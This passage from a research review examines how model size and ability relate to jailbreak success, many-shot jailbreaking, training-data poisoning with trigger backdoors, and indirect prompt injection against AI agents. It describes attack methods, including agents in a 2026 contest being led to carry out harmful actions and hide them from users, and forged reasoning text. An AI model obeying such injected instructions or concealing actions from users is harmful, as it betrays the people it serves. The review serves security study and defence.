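| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 40.6% |

The largest model was the safest against direct requests but the weakest against SimpleAdaptive, and neither trend is visible in the average.

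The correlations across 59 models also mix 15 families, each with its own training, so they cannot isolate the effect of size. In the StableLM 2 family, direct requests succeeded 75.7 percent of the time against the chat model with 1.6 billion parameters and 18.6 percent of the time against the one with 12 billion. AutoDAN attacks succeeded more often against the larger model, at 85.7 percent compared with 65.7 percent for the smaller one.

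Training could change a model's vulnerability a great deal without changing its size. One developer released two versions of MiniCPM with 2 billion parameters. Both were trained on example answers, and the second was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. The average jailbreak success rate was 41.7 percent for the first version and 60.5 percent for the second. Wang and colleagues found that the success rate was also higher after preference optimisation in most other such pairs. Direct preference optimisation can teach a model to refuse, but only if the preferred replies include refusals.

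### Two tests from late 2026

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found a much clearer benefit from size. The study gave each of twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. It also recorded incoherent replies, which were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. The last column below subtracts the share of incoherent replies from the success rate with templates, to show what the rate would be if the judge had wrongly counted every incoherent reply as a success.

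| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Request in a template | Minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
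| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, attack success fell steeply as model size increased. Jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18, depending on the model, so a low success rate on plain requests is poor evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks. The models still ranked in nearly the same order with plain requests as with the templates.

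Two models don't fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was jailbroken half as often as Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, although it is about half the size. Mixtral was jailbroken more than twice as often as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. If 13 billion is the right measure of its size, its result roughly fits the trend. But DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it was jailbroken about as often as the largest Qwen2.5 model.

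In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks separately for each openly available model. Success peaked in the middle of the size range they tested, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. They suggest that a model's capacity may affect how well it follows a complicated attack and recognises the intent behind it, but they did not test this.

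A peak like this could arise from two opposing effects if an attack succeeds only when the model both understands the prompt and fails to refuse.

| Model | Understands the attack | Fails to refuse once it understands | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Medium | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Large | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The attack succeeds equally often against both models, but when they understand it, the large model complies half as often as the small one. A study would report that size increases vulnerability if it covered only the first two rows, and the opposite if it covered only the last two.

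Models of similar size performed very differently in the same tests. Among eleven models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the success rate of the stronger attack ranged from 50.1 percent against a Mistral model to 74.8 percent against OpenChat.

### The same model trained twice

Studies of model size usually test only one training run of each model, so they don't measure how much behavior varies between runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this variation for models with 1 billion parameters. They started from models that another project had pretrained on 25 data recipes, which are different ways of selecting and filtering text. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the training text.

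Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different random order each time. This produced 150 models of the same size (25 × 3 × 2). Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge decided whether each reply was a refusal.

The models failed to refuse at rates ranging from 21.1 to 36.3 percent, after correction for the judge's errors.

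| Source of the difference between models | Share of the variation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Order of examples in safety training | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide, but the estimates attribute about half of the variation to chance in training, which no developer chooses.

Before the correction, a single model's failure rate estimated the average for its recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so two models with the same expected rate could end up almost 10 points apart. If other developers' models vary as much, the 12-point gap between the two Llama 3.2 models in Pal's test is only slightly more than chance could produce, while the drop of almost 39 points between the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion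 parameters is far too large for chance to explain.

Chance had an even greater influence on which jailbreaks worked. Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of pairs of models across prompts and corrected for the noise of having only 20 replies to each prompt.

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different safety-training orders | 0.984 |
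| The same data recipe, with different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data therefore changed which jailbreaks succeeded almost as much as pretraining on different data did. Even reusing the seed hardly made the results more consistent, because small differences in how the processors add numbers build up over a long run. Models from such repeated runs correlated at only 0.844.

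The team also compared 91 jailbreak templates. The best template for one model was still the best in 67 percent of cases after a new round of safety training, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, their order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from another run of the same recipe. A study that compares a small and a large model using a few templates could therefore get a different answer if one developer pretrained its model again.

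An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how much refusal can vary at a fixed model size. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activations that is linked to refusal. Chang and colleagues pushed one model's activations along this direction while it wrote its replies. The failure rate was 74 percent with a strong push away from refusal, 48 percent with no push, and 21 percent with a strong push towards refusal. For each prompt, they then made one model match another's position along its own refusal direction. That single number per prompt accounted for about half of the extra disagreement between models from different pretraining runs.

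The study also includes smaller models, with 150 and 300 million parameters, pretrained on one of the recipes and given the same safety training. Different runs disagreed at these sizes too, with correlations of 0.784 and 0.770, compared with 0.814 for the 1-billion-parameter models on that recipe. None of the other studies comes closer to holding data and safety training fixed across sizes, but pretraining length differed. The largest models had trained for 69,369 steps, while the team used the smaller ones as they were after 37,500 and 45,000. Some of the smaller models also came from runs that continued well past that point, so their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, may have differed. A difference in robustness between these sizes could therefore come from the extra training as easily as from the extra parameters.

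### Why the results conflict

Pal and Wang and colleagues happened to test five of the same models, and both used published jailbreak templates.

| Model | Parameters | Success in Pal's test | Success in the test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 65.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 65.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 53.8% | 16.9% |
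| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 25.4% | 28.0% |

The two tests gave very different results. Phi-3.5-mini is the safest of the five models in one test and the second weakest in the other. Jailbreaks succeed 12 points less often on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one in one test, and almost 10 points more often in the other. The tests used different requests, templates, judges and decoding settings. Wang and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while Pal left most of the small models on settings that choose partly at random. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time to find out which matters most.

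Automatic judges are a likely source of error. Two members of Chang's team labelled a sample of replies from the 150 models by hand and counted 29.7 percent as failures to refuse, while the automatic judge counted 54.9 percent. The judge detected nearly all the real failures, but almost half of the replies it marked as failures were refusals or nonsense.

If a judge detects a share s of the real successes and wrongly reports a share f of the other replies, a true success rate p appears as

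observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

In that sample s was about 0.98 and, judging by the published shares, f was about 0.37. True rates of 10 and 50 percent would then appear as 43 and 67 percent, so a gap of 40 points would shrink to 24. Error rates that are the same for every model therefore hide part of the effect of size. But if f were 0.37 for a small model and 0.02 for a large one, and both had a true rate of 10 percent, their rates would appear to be 43 and 12 percent, and the large model would seem much safer when it was not.

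Some evidence suggests that judges make more mistakes on weaker models. In Pal's study, one person checked about 80 replies from each model. That person's agreement with the judge was 0.91 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the smallest, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the checked replies were typical of the rest, these values correspond to roughly 1 disagreement in 80 for the largest model and 11 in 80 for the smallest. Across the twelve models, lower agreement closely tracked higher attack success.

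The 11 disagreements are not enough to explain the whole trend. Even if all of them were false successes and came from the 40 or so checked replies to templates, the smallest model's success rate would fall from 71 to about 43 percent, still more than three times the rate for the largest.

Incoherent replies are a particular problem with small models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave them to 31.1 percent of the prompts with templates, compared with 1.4 percent for the largest. A judge may count a muddled reply with harmful fragments as a success, which makes the small model look less safe, or as a failure, which makes it look safer than its training made it. After incoherent replies are subtracted from the successes in Pal's results, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters are almost level, at 39.7 and 38.9 percent. The subtraction is deliberately harsh and probably excludes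 some harmful replies, but it suggests that the apparent improvement between these two sizes may be mostly an improvement in coherence.

The drop between 7 and 72 billion parameters remains after the subtraction, but the smaller and larger models were also run differently. Pal ran the models with fewer than 8 billion parameters on a free cloud processor from Google, after compressing them to 4 bits per parameter, and reached the larger open models through a commercial service. Compression can weaken refusal, although earlier work cited in the study found that the effect at 4 bits is usually mild. A commercial provider may also filter requests or replies. The study did not run any model both ways, which would have separated these effects from size. The exceptions suggest that these effects do not fully explain the drop, since Phi-3.5-mini did well despite compression and Mixtral did badly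 through the commercial service.

Studies that allow many attempts per request will also usually show smaller differences between model sizes. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 tries at a request would succeed about 97 percent of the time against a model that complies on 12.6 percent of attempts, and almost always against one that complies on 70.8 percent. A difference of about 58 points per attempt would shrink to about 3 points per request. This calculation is simplified, because some requests are much harder than others and so attempts are not really independent.

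Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens a model may write can shift the measured success rate by up to 30 percent when replies are scored by the simple word-matching that earlier studies used. They therefore fixed the number at 512.

Some disagreement would remain even with better measurement, because developers do not give all their models the same safety training. In Pal's comparison, the small Llama models are from version 3.2 and the large one is from version 3.1. Which model sizes are more vulnerable also depends on the attack, as the results for Qwen3 and Ehghaghi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 show.

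### The abilities of attacker and target

Language models now write many jailbreaks, so researchers can measure the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four attacks in which the attacking model writes prompts in ordinary language. Most models refuse to help with jailbreaking, so the researchers first trained 22 of them on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their refusals without changing their size.

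They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers, and the relation was nearly linear. Models with higher scores were also harder to attack. The best success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62 percent, then quickly above that.

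For each target, Panfilov and colleagues modelled the success rate p as a function of the gap in ability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = k·gap + m

The gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's score, and p is transformed the same way. The constants k and m describe how a particular target responds. The following example uses illustrative values of k = 2 and m = 1.5 for every target.

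| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 0.9 | 96% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 82% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.9 | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 82% |

In the last two rows, the target is the same, but a better attacker almost doubled the success rate. No measure of the target alone, such as parameter count or test score, could predict this. The main advantage of using the gap is that it also accounts for the attacker. This may help explain why studies with different attackers reach different conclusions about size.

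It is harder to say whether a target's ability predicts its vulnerability better than its size does when the attacker stays the same. Larger models in a family are usually more capable, so the same downward trend could appear with either measure. Ability at least allows a fairer comparison between families and generations, because a recent small model can be more capable than an older one many times its size.

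The curve for targets accounts for 83 percent of the variation, but only after the team left out four early Llama models, with 7, 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All four were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which later Llama models seem to have had less of. A developer can therefore make a model much more robust than its ability or size would suggest.

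The team also used the trend to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast requires a human score on the multiple-choice test, which they set at 89.8 percent. Such a test is a doubtful measure of how well a person can talk a model into something, although models' scores on subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted their success as attackers better than their scores in science and mathematics.

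A model already in use should become easier to jailbreak over time, because its own capability score is fixed while anyone can download a more capable attacker as new open models appear. A jailbreak test therefore goes out of date even if the developer never changes the model, and a comparison between a small and a large model holds only for the attackers used in the test.

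## Attacks that use the abilities of larger models

A larger model's abilities may make it easier to attack, although the capability-gap model treats ability only as protection. Developers build larger models to learn faster and follow complicated instructions better, and a model can apply both skills to an attacker's text. Long jailbreak prompts that worked on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model but failed on a much smaller one suggest that this happens. The same abilities might also help a model recognise an attack, so argument alone cannot settle which effect is stronger.

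An attacker can put examples in a prompt, documents in the training data, or instructions in something the model reads while it works. If a model's abilities mainly help attackers, attacks on larger models should need fewer examples, and larger models should learn more readily from poisoned documents and follow hidden instructions more often.

### Examples in a long prompt

During 2023, the longest prompt that a public language model could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, the length of several novels. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that uses these longer prompts in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful questions and answers, arranged these as an invented conversation with an assistant, and put the question they wanted answered at the end.

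Five such examples did not work on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. For yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models compared, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The examples did not have to cover the topic of the final question, as long as they were varied.

The attack works because language models pick up patterns from the examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Users rely on this in-context learning when they show a model a few worked answers before asking for another. Anil and colleagues found that the attack's success followed a power law:

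−𝔼[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and 𝔼 is the average over questions. The left side falls as the attack gets more effective. C sets how hard the attack is with few examples, α sets how quickly the model learns from more of them, and K is the part of the left side that remains however many examples the attack uses. The following values assume C is 8 and K is 0.

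| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the harmful reply if α = 0.25 | Probability if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 256 | 14% | 61% |

A test with a single example would rate these two models as equally safe.

The team attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer examples for the same chance of success. This is good evidence that ability can help an attacker, but it comes from one developer's models. The published chart labels them only from "tiny" to "huge", without parameter counts, so outsiders cannot work out how fast the exponent grows with size. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which supports the formula but not the trend with size.

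Learning from harmless examples, such as trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues suspect that the same mechanism is responsible for both this learning and the attack. If so, suppressing the mechanism to stop the attack might make the model worse at ordinary work.

Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. Training models specifically to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples had the same effect. Short attacks then failed more often, but adding examples still raised the chance of success at about the same rate.

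The formula also implies that raising C protects a model less if the model learns faster. If K is 0, the number of examples an attacker needs is proportional to C^(1/α). If training raises C by 50%, an attacker needs about 5.1 times as many examples when α is 0.25, but only 2.25 times as many when α is 0.5. Attackers can lower C again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

A much simpler defence, putting a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt, worked better. For a prompt with 205 examples, the warning reduced the attack's success rate on requests involving deception from 61 to 2 percent. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered it only to 54 percent. The team did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way around it. The model's ability helped the defender here, because the warning works only if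 the model can understand and follow it.

### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can poison this data by planting text that teaches a model something harmful. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

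*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models learn more from poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 percent) were poisoned. Another language model scored the results, and the team measured how far each score had risen after five passes through the data.

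| What the poisoned examples taught | Extra rise in score per unit of log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards one politician | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives a later year | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if size made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the relation was significant for harmful questions and political hostility but not for the backdoor in code. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on the harmful questions, where scores run from 0 to 1.

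Gemma 2 was probably an exception to the trend, with its larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. The trend is significant for all three tasks when Gemma 2 is excluded, but excluding the one family that contradicts a trend is bound to strengthen it. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which may explain the exception better than any robustness in the larger versions.

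The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of size. Replies to the harmful questions scored higher for being specific and convincing, as well as for not being refusals. If a large and a small model both stop refusing entirely, the large one will probably score higher because it knows more. Bowen and colleagues offer two other explanations, that larger models need fewer examples to learn any behaviour and that their safety training may be easier to remove. They suggest comparing how fast models learn harmful and harmless behaviour to find out which is right.

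*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning during pretraining. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team used. Few attackers could plant that many, so large models seemed fairly safe.

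The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens. A successful attack makes the model write gibberish whenever it sees the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size.

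The number of documents stayed the same while the training data grew, so their share of the data fell. A common rule is to train a model with N parameters on about 20N tokens. The 250 documents had about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share was about 420,000/(20N), or 21,000/N.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
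| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Had the percentage mattered, the attack on the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. It worked with 250.

Model size and the amount of clean text grew together in this comparison, so the team also varied the clean text alone. They trained models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the usual amount, which made little difference. In a separate experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. This is plausible, since clean text seldom contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to change the model's response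 to the trigger. Clean text may still have some effect, because a backdoor in a Pythia model slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text alone.

Larger models learned more than smaller ones from the same number of poisoned examples in Bowen's tests, but about the same amount in Souly's. The difference isn't due to Bowen's team reporting poisoning as a percentage and Souly's team as a number, because every dataset in Bowen's study had 5,000 examples, so a given percentage meant the same number of poisoned examples for every model.

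Souly and colleagues consider the results compatible, because a larger model's faster learning could offset the dilution from extra clean text. But they found little dilution to offset in their own experiments, so model size probably had little effect on their backdoor either. The tasks may explain the rest of the difference, since writing a convincing harmful answer takes ability and writing gibberish doesn't.

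Even if larger models are no more susceptible to each poisoned document, they are harder to protect, because more training text gives an attacker more places to plant 250 documents and makes them harder to find. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data contained about 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 was poisoned. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about checking therefore applies to the training data, although it applies poorly to the parameters.

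The experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most tested simple behaviours such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. They cite an earlier study in which backdoors were more likely to survive in large models, but Hubinger and colleagues, who ran that study, did not plant them during pretraining.

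### An early test of injected instructions

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, one of which tested prompt injection. The prompt told a model to repeat or capitalise each sentence it received and not to follow any instructions in them. After a few examples, the model received a sentence that was itself an instruction, such as a request to list the Seven Dwarves. The model was supposed to repeat or capitalise this sentence like the others.

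The smallest models could not do the copying task. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse in every family. Training a model with about 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes roughly that much computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first became able to follow the pattern in the examples, and later the injected instruction. This is the clearest example of a new ability that an attacker can use, although "larger" in this study means more training computation, whether from more parameters or more text.

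The experiment measured the loss on the correct text, not the number of injected instructions obeyed, although people often summarise the result by saying that larger models obeyed more often. If the probability a model gives the correct next word falls from 10 to 1 percent, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, even if the model would usually have written something else in both cases. Larger models' worse scores may therefore partly reflect greater confidence in a wrong answer.

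The trend may not continue either. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven winning tasks, performance improved again in sufficiently large models. Most of the models in the contest had also only been pretrained, so they were unlikely to prioritize a developer's instruction over one in the text they were copying. But further training did not necessarily help. At large scale, the worst results came from model families trained to follow instructions or to produce replies that people preferred.

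### Public contests against AI agents

Prompt injection became a more serious threat when developers began to build agents, models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a company's database. An agent that obeys an injected instruction may send out private data or change a file. The attacker can type the instruction as the user, which is a direct attack, or the agent can find it in something it reads, which is an indirect attack.

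*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a public contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. The success rate was 27.1 percent for indirect attacks and 5.7 percent for direct ones.

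The organisers found no consistent link between a model's robustness and its size or ability. They describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more able, yet it was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed considerably in robustness. Across the whole group, more able models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions.

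*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that focused on indirect attacks, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of its summary. Attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so the success rates probably overstate the danger of a single attempt.

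| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

In the Claude family, the more able models resisted attacks better, the opposite of what the argument about ability predicts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more able and less vulnerable than its Nova 1 Premier. Across families, ability mattered much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

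Attacks can cause harm even when few attempts succeed. Attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An agent that reads thousands of emails and web pages a day may encounter many attacks.

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models, though these percentages are rough because the collection included only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus. Attacks that beat a robust model seem to exploit something that most models share. If following instructions well were the main weakness, we would expect at least some attacks to work on the most able models and fail on weaker ones.

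### Ability in place of size

Most developers in these contests do not publish parameter counts, so researchers have to use ability as a stand-in for size. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). Ability therefore accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in vulnerability, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten.

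Thirteen models are too few to show that ability makes no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with greater ability strongly protecting models, having no effect, or making them modestly more vulnerable.

The result is even weaker as evidence about size, because scores also rise with better training data, newer methods and more reasoning time. These other influences could hide a real effect of size on vulnerability or create a false link between the two. For example, developers have worked harder to defend against prompt injection as agents have spread, so newer models may be both more capable and better defended for reasons other than size.

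The same problem affects the comparison within the Claude family. Opus is reputed to be Anthropic's largest model in that generation, but the company has not published parameter counts, and nobody outside it knows whether the three models received the same safety training. The order supports the claim that Anthropic's more able models resisted better, but it does not show that extra parameters were the cause.

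### Reasoning time

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This uses more computation without adding parameters, and it might help a model detect that an instruction came from an email rather than its user. Earlier research suggested that this improves robustness, but the evidence from the contests is mixed.

In the 2025 contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than earlier Gemini models without reasoning. Because that comparison is between different models, it is weak evidence of the effect of reasoning itself.

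Dziemian and colleagues tested Kimi K2 with and without reasoning on 2,449 attacks that had each worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time with reasoning and 35 percent without. The real benefit of reasoning may be larger, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the version with reasoning, and none for having worked on the version without it.

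The contest also provides indirect evidence that a lack of reasoning did not cause Haiku's higher rate. Haiku 4.5 came last even though it ran with reasoning switched on, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 ran without it. If reasoning helps, this difference favoured Haiku.

Attackers may also be able to exploit reasoning by imitating it. The most successful strategy in 2026 was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning and already contained a decision to comply. Its success rate was 4.3 percent, slightly ahead of the next two strategies at 4.1 and 4.0 percent. Most of the models had reasoning switched off, and the strategy might work better or worse with it switched on.

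### Models released in 2026

Recent models resist attacks much better in some settings than in others. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards.

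If the attempts had been independent, the attack success rate would have reached about 98 percent within 20 tries. The lower rate after 200 tries suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time, while others defeated it easily. A model of fixed size can therefore look secure or insecure depending on the task and the number of attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family showed the reverse order from the Claude family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injections, as updated in August 2026, of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. If the names, which mean sun, earth and moon, follow the models' sizes, the largest was the most vulnerable. But the rates differ by less than one percentage point, and training may again explain the differences. Direct attacks written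 by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time.

Developers' summaries do not always settle whether a new model is more robust. Anthropic reported that attacks in a prompt-injection test from Gray Swan had their lowest success rate yet against Claude Mythos 5, and that the model's resistance to attacks on agents was broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same document that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both can be true if the model improved on one test and got worse on others.

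OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time on a set of jailbreaks requesting help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the more able model, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Its safety overview says the improvement holds over longer interactions, which give an attacker more chances to get past a model's refusals.

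According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable blocks a dangerous request that Mythos would answer, the number of parameters cannot be the reason.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly such protections can change. OpenAI supplied an early version of the model without its usual separate filters, and this version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused the requests throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Less than three weeks passed between SecureBio's first access to the model and its final report.
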